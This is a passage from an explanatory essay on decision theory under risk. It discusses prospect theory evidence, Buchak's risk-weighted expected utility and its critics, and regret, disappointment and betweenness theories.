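with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less, whether the person is gaining or losing. The 2.25 measures loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function has the shape of an inverted S, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91.

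These parameter estimates are medians from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Most of the gambles had two possible outcomes, and few of the stakes were larger than $400, so the estimates shouldn't be applied to stakes in the millions. On the 1992 value function, $5 million is worth about four times as much as $1 million, so someone with these parameters would choose B over A and not show Allais's original pattern. But they would make the typical choices in the $3,000 and $4,000 version of the common-ratio problem.

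The students' choices followed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern:

| | Chance of 10% or less | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | risk-seeking in 78% of choices | risk-averse in 88% |
| Losses | risk-averse in 80% | risk-seeking in 87% |

The full pattern held for 22 of the 25 students.

The left-hand column explains how the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose a ticket offers a 1% chance of $400, so its expected payout is $4. Someone with the 1992 parameters will pay up to about $6 for it, even if they count the price as a loss. They will also pay up to about $10 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $400, although the expected loss is only $4. Overweighting the 1% makes the prize more attractive and the loss more frightening. An expected utility maximizer whose utility of wealth is concave throughout might buy the insurance but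 would never buy the ticket.

At the median, the students were indifferent between a 1% chance of winning $400 and a sure gain of $12, and between a 1% chance of losing $400 and a sure loss of $14. But extending the curve to much smaller probabilities would be risky. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion exists for small stakes. According to *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, these researchers rely on the 1979 definition, which under the 1992 theory can fail to separate loss aversion from differences in how people weight gains and losses.

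### Does an outcome's rank matter?

The basic patterns behind prospect theory have held up well. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and a large team asked 4,098 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's original questions and reproduced almost all of the results, though some effects were weaker. Replications like this support the theory's broad account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, but they hardly test whether weights depend on rank. For a gamble with one prize and otherwise nothing, the 1979 and 1992 theories can make the same prediction.

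Bernheim and Sprenger therefore used gambles with three outcomes, X, Y and Z, where Z is the smallest. They added a small amount to Y and measured how much they could subtract from Z before the subject no longer preferred the changed gamble. The more weight a person gives to Y relative to Z, the larger this cut. They then compared gambles in which X was below Y with gambles in which X was above Y. The probabilities stayed the same, but Y moved from the best outcome to the middle one. Standard estimates of cumulative prospect theory imply that this move should reduce Y's weight and shrink the cut by 22% to 46%. The measured cut changed by no more than 3% in either direction.

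Rank would make no difference if people weighted outcomes by their actual probabilities, but Bernheim and Sprenger's subjects did not do this. When the researchers varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the responses implied a curved weighting function. The 1979 version of prospect theory, in which weights ignore rank, fitted these data better. But because it weights each outcome separately, it predicts that people will value a gamble more when one prize is split into two slightly different ones, and the subjects valued it less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with many outcomes because they are harder to understand.

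In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) defend rank dependence by arguing that the subjects were using shortcuts instead of expressing preferences. Wakker (2023) made further criticisms in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*. One possible shortcut is to ignore X because it is the same in both options. Bernheim and Sprenger had already run a version in which X differed between the options, and still found no effect of rank. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger later changed the design to address five concerns about it and got the same result. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss as a quirk of one procedure, although the two sides still disagree about which procedures reveal preferences.

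Another problem comes from gambles that earlier experimenters had mostly neglected. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied both of Allais's examples with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. They found the classic patterns close to the classic probabilities, but across much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the pattern from Allais's first example was reversed. People also liked mixtures of options. They tended to find a sure $27 more attractive when it came with a small chance of being replaced by a gamble on $35, even if they would not take that gamble outright. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory, in their usual forms, predicts this combination of results.

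McGranaghan and colleagues suggest that people trade off the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings are likely to be. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) had proposed a related explanation, that people are especially averse to receiving nothing. Choosing B over A introduces a chance of getting nothing, while C and D both usually leave the person with nothing. Their experiments supported this "zero effect" and gave little support to the idea that people value certainty for its own sake. Both proposals can explain why people choose A and D without assuming an inverted-S curve, but researchers have tested them much less than prospect theory.

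### Are these attitudes to risk at all?

A more radical criticism is that the patterns have little to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value ordinary gambles and riskless "mirrors" of them. For example, the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50. According to Klement's *Casting doubt on risk preferences*, the experiment had 673 volunteers and used a set of 100 boxes with money in them. One box opened at random determined the payment for a gamble, while all the boxes counted for a mirror, so a person could work out its payment exactly.

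People valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles, and often just as far from the expected value. They seemed to overweight small probabilities and to be averse to losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and people could not lose. Those who showed these patterns more strongly in the mirrors also did so in the gambles. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes comes from mistakes in handling complicated descriptions, not from preferences about risk.

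The critics mainly argue that many subjects misunderstood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that 75% of subjects made errors on the comprehension questions. These subjects also chose dominated options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies, and the critics attribute the match between gambles and mirrors to them. One of the critics added on the blog Data Colada that Oprea's paper does not explain how complexity would lead to the particular mistakes that prospect theory predicts.

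Oprea replied that the result still holds for the average valuation among subjects who made no errors. He argues that the median hides a clear skew in their answers towards the mistakes prospect theory predicts. Both claims could be true if most people who understood the mirrors valued them sensibly, while a minority made large errors in the same direction.

Larger experiments have since favored the critics on the main point. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied caution about small stakes and the common-ratio effect in several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total, comparing risky tasks with similar riskless ones. When they stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk, or looked only at the tasks each person had understood, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones.

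Confusion about the instructions therefore cannot explain most of the behavior in these risky tasks, but other kinds of mistake might. Bernheim and colleagues found that their checks of understanding missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the riskless tasks, where they could identify bad choices objectively. The checks may miss even more when the choice involves risk, so some people who pass them and still choose as Allais expected may be making a mistake they would want to correct.

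## Is it rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes?

Some people who choose A and D in Allais's problem may be confused, but others can give a reason for their choice and stand by it after hearing the objections. Lara Buchak thinks their choice can be rational. Quiggin had proposed the rank-dependent formula as a description of behavior, and her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends it as a standard of rational choice.

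### Risk-weighted expected utility

Besides utilities and probabilities, Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, counts a third attitude, which is how much the agent cares about what happens if things go relatively badly as opposed to relatively well. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of a gamble is Quiggin's formula with the agent's risk function r in place of w:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

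The probabilities are now the agent's own degrees of belief, and r has to rise continuously, without ever being flat.

Suppose r(p) = p² and the agent faces an even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility. It is sure of getting at least 0 and has a 0.5 chance of getting 100 more, so

REU = 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25.

The two outcomes are equally likely, but the bad one gets three quarters of the weight. The philosopher Rachael Briggs calls an agent with this risk function Rhoda. Rhoda would take a sure 26 units over the toss. No expected utility maximizer could do this, because the units are utility, not dollars. An agent whose r(p) lies above p is daring instead of cautious.

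Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, calculate that Rhoda is so cautious that she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299 if her utility were proportional to money.

Stefánsson and Bradley warned that talk of a separate attitude to risk is empty unless someone can measure utility without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. Buchak does this by comparing gambles that rank the same events in the same order, since each event then has the same weight in both gambles, whatever the risk function is. Two improvements are equally large for an agent if it would trade one for the other within such gambles. We can infer from its bets which events it thinks more likely, and the risk function accounts for the rest of its preferences. Briggs (2015), reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, explains that preferences satisfying Buchak's axioms determine a unique probability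 function and risk function, and determine utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

### Why the trade-off might be up to the agent

Buchak treats decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue one's ends, whatever they are. An agent's ends determine how good each outcome would be, and its evidence determines how likely each is. The agent may still have to choose between an act that guarantees something decent and one that might achieve much more or nothing at all. Buchak argues that neither its ends nor its evidence determines how it should make this trade-off, so rational agents can make it differently.

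But they can't differ without limit. Her idea, according to Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), is that improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, but not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. So r must always rise, because if it were flat somewhere, the agent would sometimes be indifferent to a better chance of a better outcome.

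In expected utility theory, a 20% chance of a prize always adds twice as much value to a gamble as a 10% chance of it. For Rhoda, it adds four times as much if the alternative is nothing (0.04 of the prize's utility instead of 0.01). She agrees with everyone else about how good the prize is, but she thinks the value of a chance depends on what else the gamble might bring, which the sure-thing principle denies.

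Buchak also appeals to what people say on reflection. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) describes a 1968 study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to choose between Allais's options and then to pick the more logical of two written arguments about the choices. In one experiment, 40% made the choices Allais expected, but 80% preferred the argument for those choices. In a second, which described the options more qualitatively, 50% preferred that argument. Buchak thinks it significant that people often stand by these preferences, because they usually want to correct intransitive preferences when someone points them out.

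This shows that the reasoning is attractive, not that it is correct, and people may choose A and D for other reasons. The philosopher James Joyce attributes these choices to an irrational mixture of loss aversion and a shifting sense of the status quo. Buchak cites a small study of choices about health in which seven people explained both of their Allais-type choices. Two gave reasons like hers, two like Joyce's, and three a mixture. So both explanations probably apply to some people. Whether Buchak's reason is a good one depends on whether acting on it leads to trouble.

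### Can expected utility theory absorb these preferences?

One response is that Rhoda's choices are rational but do not require a new theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, shows that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can if we describe the outcomes differently. Winning 100 on a coin toss then counts as a different outcome from receiving 100 for certain, so it can have a different utility.

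To find the new utility of an outcome, Pettigrew multiplies the old one by the outcome's decision weight and divides by its probability. For Rhoda's coin toss, this gives:

- Winning: 100 × 0.25/0.5 = 50.
- Losing: 0 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.

The ordinary expected utility of the toss is now 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, the same as its REU.

Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* argues that this is more than a trick. A cautious person who wins a gamble knows they were lucky, so they may value the prize less than if it had been guaranteed. In other cases, too, people care about how an outcome comes about. Most of us would think it worse to kill a prisoner ourselves than for a firing squad to do it, even though the prisoner dies either way.

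Critics usually worry that redescription makes expected utility theory empty, because if no two acts share an outcome, we can choose utilities to fit any ranking of acts. Pettigrew avoids this by deriving all the new utilities from the old ones with a single risk function. Buchak concedes that this works, but objects that the new utilities do not measure anything recognizable. For example, suppose we add 100 to all of Rhoda's original utilities, which should make no difference. The toss is now between 100 and 200, and Pettigrew's method assigns 150 to losing and 100 to winning, so losing now has a higher utility than winning, although Rhoda's preferences between gambles have not changed.

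This seems a good reason to prefer Buchak's description, but the choice of description matters little. If Pettigrew is right, Rhoda's choices are still rational, and expected utility theory does not rule out choosing A and D.

A second argument of Pettigrew's does count against Rhoda. He treats the value an agent gives an act as an estimate of the utility it will produce. Suppose Rhoda can bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, where a correct bet yields a utility of 100 and an incorrect one yields 0. She values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other 0, so her squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. An expected utility maximizer values each bet at 50, so the squared errors add up to only 5,000. Rhoda's estimates are therefore certain to be less accurate overall.

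Buchak replies that an act's value is a ranking of the act as a means to the agent's ends, not a forecast, and Rhoda thinks that worse possibilities should matter more in this ranking. This does not lead her to choose badly, since she takes the sure 50 and neither bet is certain to beat it. The reply is convincing as far as it goes. To show that Rhoda's preferences are irrational, it would help to have a case in which she is certain to do worse, not just one in which the values she assigns are worse.

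### Refusing free information

Briggs offers such a case, based on Allais's first choice. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Option A is then worth 1 to Rhoda, and option B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she prefers A.

Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is numbered 1–11 or 12–100, and to pay her a small bonus, worth 0.005, for listening. If she hears "12–100", both options pay $1 million. If she hears "1–11", A still pays $1 million, but B now has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, so she would switch to B.

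The table shows what she could end up with under each plan, and how she values the plan before she learns anything:

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, choose A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline, choose B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Listen, choose A | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Listen, choose B | 0.005 | 2.005 | 1.005 | 0.9951 |

Rhoda's favorite plan is to listen and then choose A. But if she listens and learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she will want B. An expected utility maximizer never has this conflict, because the sure-thing principle ensures that the plan that looks best beforehand still looks best whatever the agent learns. What Rhoda does depends on how she deals with her future preferences.

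**Naive choice.** A naive agent takes the first step of whichever plan it currently prefers, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. Naive Rhoda listens, intending to choose A, and then chooses B if her ticket is among the first eleven. A bookie can exploit her more directly by offering her a choice between A and a version of B that pays 0.005 more on every ticket. She picks A. The bookie then tells her which group her ticket is in and charges her 0.001 to switch. She pays to switch whichever group it is in, although she could have had the improved B for free.

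**Sophisticated choice.** A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose and treats that as fixed. Sophisticated Rhoda expects to switch to B if she listens, so she compares the last plan in the table, worth 0.9951, with choosing A without the information, worth 1. She turns down the information and the bonus, and would even pay a little to avoid hearing the information. Yet if she had listened and then chosen A, she would have been better off whichever ticket she held.

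An agent who practices resolute choice settles on a plan and sticks to it. If Rhoda is resolute, she listens, chooses A and gets 1.005 for certain. To stick to her plan, she may have to choose an option she values at 1 over one she now values at 1.65.

Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational, but claims that the other two leave Rhoda with a defense. If resolute choice is rational, she avoids doing worse for certain. If it isn't, she must think of her later self much as she would think of another person, whose choices she can influence but not make, so "listen and choose A" was never one of her options. She is like a player in a game where each side does the best it can given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than they might have been, though neither is irrational.

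Briggs objects that a sequence of acts can be available even if the agent can't choose all of it at any one time. Rhoda could listen, and she could then choose A. Buchak answers that this mixes two views of agency. If Rhoda can choose the whole sequence, she should be resolute and choose it, but if she has to treat her later choice as fixed, nobody can blame her for not choosing the sequence now.

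The second defense would excuse too much. Gustafsson's candidate with cyclic preferences paid the dean $20 for nothing because they foresaw their own later choice, and Rhoda declines the bonus for the same reason. If Rhoda is merely unfortunate, then so is the candidate, and Buchak, who wants to keep Transitivity, would need some other argument for it. Briggs makes the related point that REU theory may rationalize too many choices if sophisticated choice is the right model.

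Her position therefore looks stronger with resolute choice, and it seems natural for people to keep to a plan made for good reasons. But Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, and if he is right, the case for a rational Rhoda depends on the same defense that protects the candidate. This is the most serious objection to REU theory, although someone who has no trouble sticking to plans may not be very worried by it.

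### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees an agent a loss or, in a broader sense, a set that the agent can reject only by giving up a sure gain. Joyce tries to construct one for Jacob, whose utility is proportional to money and who shares Rhoda's risk function. One bookie offers to sell Jacob a ticket for 10¢ that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second bookie offers him 50¢ in return for a promise to pay $1 if the same event occurs. If he accepts both, the $1 payments cancel and he is left with a sure 40¢.

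If Jacob evaluates the offers separately, he rejects both. The ticket is worth only 0.3² × $1 = 9¢ to him, so 10¢ is too much. The promise is worth −$1 + 0.7² × $1 = −51¢, so 50¢ is too little.

Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what the agent already owns. If Jacob holds the ticket, making the promise removes his risk, and he would make it for anything over 9¢. Joyce points out that Jacob never holds the ticket, because he has already refused it. Buchak answers that he refuses it only if he ignores the second offer. If he knows about both offers, he ranks the possible combinations, sees that accepting both is best, and buys the ticket as the first step. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses out on 40¢ but never knowingly turns it down.

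This reply works better than the one to Briggs because it does not require Jacob to be resolute. Once he has the ticket, he wants to accept the second offer, so a sophisticated agent can also predict that he will. But the reply does imply that someone who maximizes REU can't evaluate a bet without considering the other risks they face, which leads to a different kind of problem.

### When the rest of life is uncertain too

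Thoma and Weisberg begin with a gamble that has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility. Its REU for Rhoda is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Now merge the two worst outcomes into a single outcome, an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth (1/2)² = 1/4 to her. The simplified gamble has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and its REU is only 4/9. Expected utility theory would give the same value before and after the merger, but REU theory doesn't, so an agent must apply REU theory to final outcomes that include everything the agent cares about.

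However, $1 million is not a final outcome. The winner may still fall ill or lose the money, or life may go much better than expected. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize in Allais's problem with a bell curve centered on that prize's utility. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², they obtain:

| Option | Prizes as final outcomes | Prizes as bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1M for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
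| B: 10% of $5M, 89% of $1M | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 11% of $1M | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| D: 10% of $5M | 0.02 | −0.073 |

Rhoda now chooses B and D, as an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would. A appealed to her because it was certain, but it is no longer certain once the rest of her life is part of the gamble.

Making her more cautious doesn't help. With a standard deviation of 0.2, Thoma and Weisberg found no exponent x for which r(p) = pˣ gives Allais's pattern. With 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but then someone who won the million would have to believe that their chance of ending up no better off than they had expected to be without it was less than 1 in 10²².

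Buchak's 2017 reply changes the model in two ways. She reduces the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3, because a logarithmic utility function would make it less than 2 for anyone who owns under about $340,000. By the same calculation, 1.3 is about right for someone who owns $5,000. She also skews the curves. A million dollars protects people from the worst possibilities, so she gives its curve a high peak and a long tail of worse outcomes, while the curve for $0 has a long tail of better ones. With a spread of 0.17, the model recovers Allais's choices for r(p) = p².

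Thoma and Weisberg answered in 2020 that 0.17 is misleading. It is a scale parameter, which equals the standard deviation for an ordinary bell curve but not for a skewed one. The true standard deviation is 0.106, about the same as the value Buchak agreed was too small. On the skewed curve, a millionaire has about a 1 in 3 million chance of a life no better than the one expected without the million. Weisberg's own chance of dying prematurely in the coming year was about 4,000 times higher. They also doubt that the skew is justified, since a million dollars makes very bad outcomes less likely but also makes very good ones more likely.

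Buchak's other reply does not depend on these numbers. Thought experiments usually ask people to set complications aside, and people who consider Allais's problem treat the million as a sure good. Their reasoning is correct for the simplified problem, and REU theory captures it, even if they would be wrong to reason the same way about real money.

In their rejoinder, Thoma and Weisberg ask why we should trust people's intuitions about such an unusual case if the same intuitions mislead them almost everywhere else. They also point out that Buchak aimed to show that ordinary cautious people are rational. If their choices are rational under her theory only when nothing else in life is uncertain, the theory seems to imply that most of them are irrational.

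Thoma and Weisberg clearly win the first exchange. The second is less one-sided, because a principle of rationality can be true even if it rarely makes a difference, and philosophers often test principles on simplified cases. But Thoma and Weisberg's result, like Mu and colleagues' theorem about small bets, suggests that background risk removes much of the practical difference between REU and expected utility. The difference may shrink further for an agent that expects to face many similar bets.

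### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

On Buchak's view, agents may choose their own trade-off between security and better prospects, which raises the question of whether they may consider only security. The classic maximin rule does this by ranking gambles only by their worst outcomes. Buchak does not accept it, because an agent that follows it is indifferent to any improvement that leaves the worst outcome unchanged. Such an agent would not care whether a gamble offered a 1% or a 99% chance of a prize, if the alternative to the prize were the same.

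Easwaran shows that the worst outcome can take priority without making the others irrelevant. Ordinary decision weights add up to one, but he lets the risk function go to infinity as p approaches 1, for example with R(p) = −log(1 − p). The worst outcome then gets infinite weight, and all the others get finite weights. An agent with this function first compares the worst outcomes of two gambles and prefers the gamble whose worst outcome is better. If the worst outcomes are equal, it compares the rest.

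Take an even chance of 2 or 0, and a second gamble with equal chances of 2, x and 0. A risk-neutral agent finds them equally good when x = 1. Their worst outcomes are the same, so Easwaran's agent uses the finite weights:

- First gamble: 2 × log 2.
- Second gamble: 2 × log(3/2) + x × log 2.

These are equal when x is about 0.83. The agent accepts a smaller middle prize because the second gamble has a lower chance of yielding 0.

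This rule respects stochastic dominance and satisfies all of Buchak's axioms except the two meant to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight. If Easwaran is right that his agents also fit her account of means and ends, that account does not by itself rule out preferring a sure dollar to a 99.9999% chance of $5 million. Someone who finds this preference irrational needs a separate reason, such as Continuity.

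In real life, most options may well have equally bad worst outcomes, since almost anything we do carries some chance of the same disaster. The choice would then depend on the finite weights, but the agent would still be extraordinarily cautious. Suppose it can double a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in return for a better life if disaster doesn't strike. With Easwaran's logarithmic function, the improvement would have to be at least about 5% of the difference in utility between disaster and its present life. Rhoda would accept the same risk for about two millionths of that difference, and an expected utility maximizer for one millionth.

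## What do regret, disappointment and betweenness theories change?

Rank-dependent theories weight an outcome by its rank among the gamble's possible outcomes, but people can be cautious for other reasons. Someone who wins $50 may be unhappy because a different option would have paid $100, or because they had hoped for more from the option they chose. In the 1980s, economists built regret theory on the first reaction and disappointment theory on the second. Others asked how much of the Independence axiom a theory can keep while still allowing Allais's choices.

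### Regret

David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. The agent compares two options state by state. If X yields x₁, …, xₙ in states with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and Y yields y₁, …, yₙ, the agent prefers X to Y when

p₁Q[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙQ[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] > 0.

The function Q converts a difference in utility into regret or its opposite, with Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q is proportional to the difference, the rule is equivalent to expected utility maximization. Regret theorists assume that large differences matter more than proportionally, so missing out on $100 once is worse than missing out on $50 twice.

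Suppose Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, utility is proportional to money, and the three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Y | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| Z | $100 | $0 | $50 |

Compared with Y, X does worse by $50 in two states and better by $100 in the third. Since 100² is more than 50² + 50², the agent prefers X. For the same reason, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X. It would pay up to about $12 for each swap, so three swaps can return it to its original option with about $36 less. Paying for even one swap means choosing a stochastically dominated gamble, because all three options give equal chances of $0, $50 and $100.

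The squares are not essential. Each of the three comparisons adds up the same three terms in a different order, so if the sum isn't zero, there is a cycle. The sum is zero for every trio of prizes only if Q is proportional, which makes the theory equivalent to expected utility. Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal argued in 2011 that transitivity also reduces a much broader class of regret theories to expected utility. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) gives counterexamples to one of the propositions behind that argument, so the broader result is less secure than the simple one.

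Loomes and Sugden did not think the cycle was a mistake. Choosing X and rejecting Y can feel different from choosing X and rejecting Z, and if that difference matters, X has no single value that applies in both comparisons. Transitivity is compelling only for options whose value doesn't depend on the alternatives. Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two options and shows that a money pump need not bankrupt an agent with cyclic preferences. In the example, an agent that considers X, Y and Z together has no reason to favor any of them.

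This is a good answer to a bookie who keeps the agent trading in a cycle forever. It is less clear that it helps against the dean in Gustafsson's second scheme, who collects $20 only once, because the candidate foresees everything and still pays for nothing.

### Do people's choices show regret?

Regret theory can explain Allais's choices, A and D, only if C and D depend on separate draws. If one numbered ticket decides all the gambles, the two options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100. Those tickets then don't affect the comparison, so the agent must choose either A and C or B and D.

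For example, let $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 1 and 1.3, and let Q square differences as before. With shared tickets, the $1 million option is preferred both times, because 0.01 × 1² = 0.010 exceeds 0.10 × 0.3² = 0.009. With separate draws, there is about a 9% chance that D pays $5 million while C pays nothing, and squaring this large difference gives 1.3² = 1.69. D is now preferred, by about 0.151 to 0.099.

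Regret theory predicts that people will choose differently between the same gambles when only the correlation between them changes. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, but they usually showed the options as a table of states, and changing the correlation also changed the number of columns. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, separated the two changes. They found that people gave an outcome more weight when it appeared in more columns, even if its total probability stayed the same. This "event-splitting" explained most of the apparent regret. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, confirmed the result, including for people who had incomplete information.

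The same problem has come up with salience theory, a newer account in which people overweight the states where the payoffs differ most. For choices between two options, it makes much the same predictions as regret theory. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event‑splitting?*, tested 296 students in Beijing on versions of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. As in earlier studies, one group saw tables that grew from three columns to four when the gambles became independent. In that group, independence increased the Allais pattern by about 33 percentage points. The other group always saw five columns, and there independence decreased the pattern by about one point on average. The pattern increased by 11 points for one set of prizes and decreased by 14 for another, whereas regret theory predicts an increase for both.

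The evidence for cycles has held up a little better. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found that people's choices cycled more often in the direction regret theory predicts than in the other. In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden found the same asymmetry and concluded that event-splitting did not cause it, though Humphrey disputed that conclusion. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (2015), Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo measured how strongly each subject responded to regret and then designed choices on which that subject ought to cycle, but very few did. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng find that correlation affects choices overall, but the effect is in the opposite direction to the one regret theory predicts and comes from a minority of subjects.

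These experiments give little reason to think regret explains the typical departures from expected utility, although people do feel regret and may well try to avoid it.

### Disappointment

Disappointment depends on what the chosen gamble led the agent to expect, not on the rejected option. In one of Bell's examples, a worker who gets a $5,000 bonus is pleased if they expected nothing and unhappy if they expected $10,000. Bell took the worker's expectation as given, which has the awkward implication that everyone would do best to expect the worst.

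Gul (1991) avoids this by tying the expectation to the gamble itself. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the gamble's own certainty equivalent, and a disappointing outcome counts 1 + β times as much as its probability. If v is the utility of the certainty equivalent, then

v = [sum of p × u over better outcomes + (1 + β) × sum of p × u over the rest] / [1 + β × probability of the rest].

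With β = 0, this is expected utility. Take β = 0.5 and utility proportional to money. In an even toss for $100 or nothing, only the $0 is disappointing, so

v = (0.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 0) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 50/1.25 = 40.

This agent is indifferent between the toss and a sure $40.

With more outcomes, v appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to guess which outcomes disappoint and then check. Consider a 20% chance of nothing, a 30% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of $100. If $50 is a disappointment, then v = (50 + 1.5 × 15)/1.25 = 58. That is more than 50, so the guess was right and the gamble is worth $58. If the top prize were only $60, the gamble would be worth about $41, so $50 would be better than that and get no extra weight. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gives a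 formula that doesn't define the value in terms of itself.

The model also produces Allais's choices. A sure million can't disappoint, so choosing B adds a 1% chance of disappointment, which gets extra weight. C and D are both likely to disappoint, so the extra weight barely affects the choice between them. With β = 0.5, the agent chooses A and D if $5 million has between about 1.10 and 1.15 times the utility of $1 million, and a larger β widens this range.

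Gul's agent can also refuse Rabin's small bets without refusing very favorable large ones, which an expected utility maximizer can't do if it refuses the small bets at every wealth level. With β = 0.5 and the rest of its wealth certain, Gul's agent refuses to risk $100 to win $110 but will risk $1,000 to win anything over $1,500. The model respects stochastic dominance, so by the theorem of Mu and colleagues, enough background risk would make the agent take the small bet too.

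Despite these advantages, economists have rarely applied the model. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, suggest this may be partly because nobody had a procedure to measure it, and they provide one.

### Betweenness and the triangle

Gul's theory drops Independence but keeps a weaker axiom, betweenness, under which a mixture of two gambles is never better or worse than both of them. So an agent that is indifferent between two gambles doesn't mind if a coin toss decides which one it gets.

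Soo Hong Chew's weighted utility theory also satisfies Betweenness. Each outcome x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a gamble is

[p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

Each outcome has a weight that stays the same whatever else is in the gamble. If w($0) = 1.5, w($100) = 1 and utility is proportional to money, the coin toss is again worth $50/1.25 = $40. In 1986, Eddie Dekel characterized a general class of preferences that satisfy Betweenness.

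These theories are easier to compare on a right triangle, with the right angle at the lower left, in which each point is a gamble over $0, $1 million and $5 million. A point's distance from the left edge is the chance of $0, its height is the chance of $5 million, and the remaining probability is the chance of $1 million. Option A is the lower left corner, and B is 0.01 to the right of A and 0.10 above it. C is on the bottom edge, 0.89 to the right of A, and D is 0.01 to the right of C and 0.10 above it. The lines from A to B and from C to D are therefore parallel, with a slope of 10.

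Now connect the gambles that an agent finds equally good:

- Under expected utility, these indifference lines are straight and parallel. If they are steeper than 10, the agent chooses A and C, and if they are flatter, B and D.
- Under Betweenness, the lines are still straight but can have different slopes. If they are steep near A and flat near C, the agent chooses A and D. In weighted utility theory with unequal weights, the lines fan out from a single point outside the triangle. In Gul's theory, they fan out among gambles worth less than $1 million and back in among better ones.
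- Under rank dependence, the lines usually curve.

A steeper line means more caution, because the agent needs a larger chance of the top prize to make up for a given chance of nothing. Under betweenness, two equally good gambles lie on the same straight line, so the agent must be equally cautious around both. As Prelec (1990) points out, betweenness therefore amounts to assuming that local risk aversion varies systematically with how good the gamble is.

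Camerer and Ho (1994) found that people often violate Betweenness and that intransitive preferences don't cause the violations. The violations were less systematic when the experimenters presented a mixture in two stages, first a draw to decide which gamble to play and then the gamble itself. Camerer and Ho also fitted data from nine studies. Gul's theory and two theories with probability weighting each add only one parameter to expected utility, and all three fitted much better than expected utility did. Gul's theory doesn't allow violations of Betweenness, but a curved weighting function can produce them, so the better fit of Gul's theory is only weak support for the axiom.

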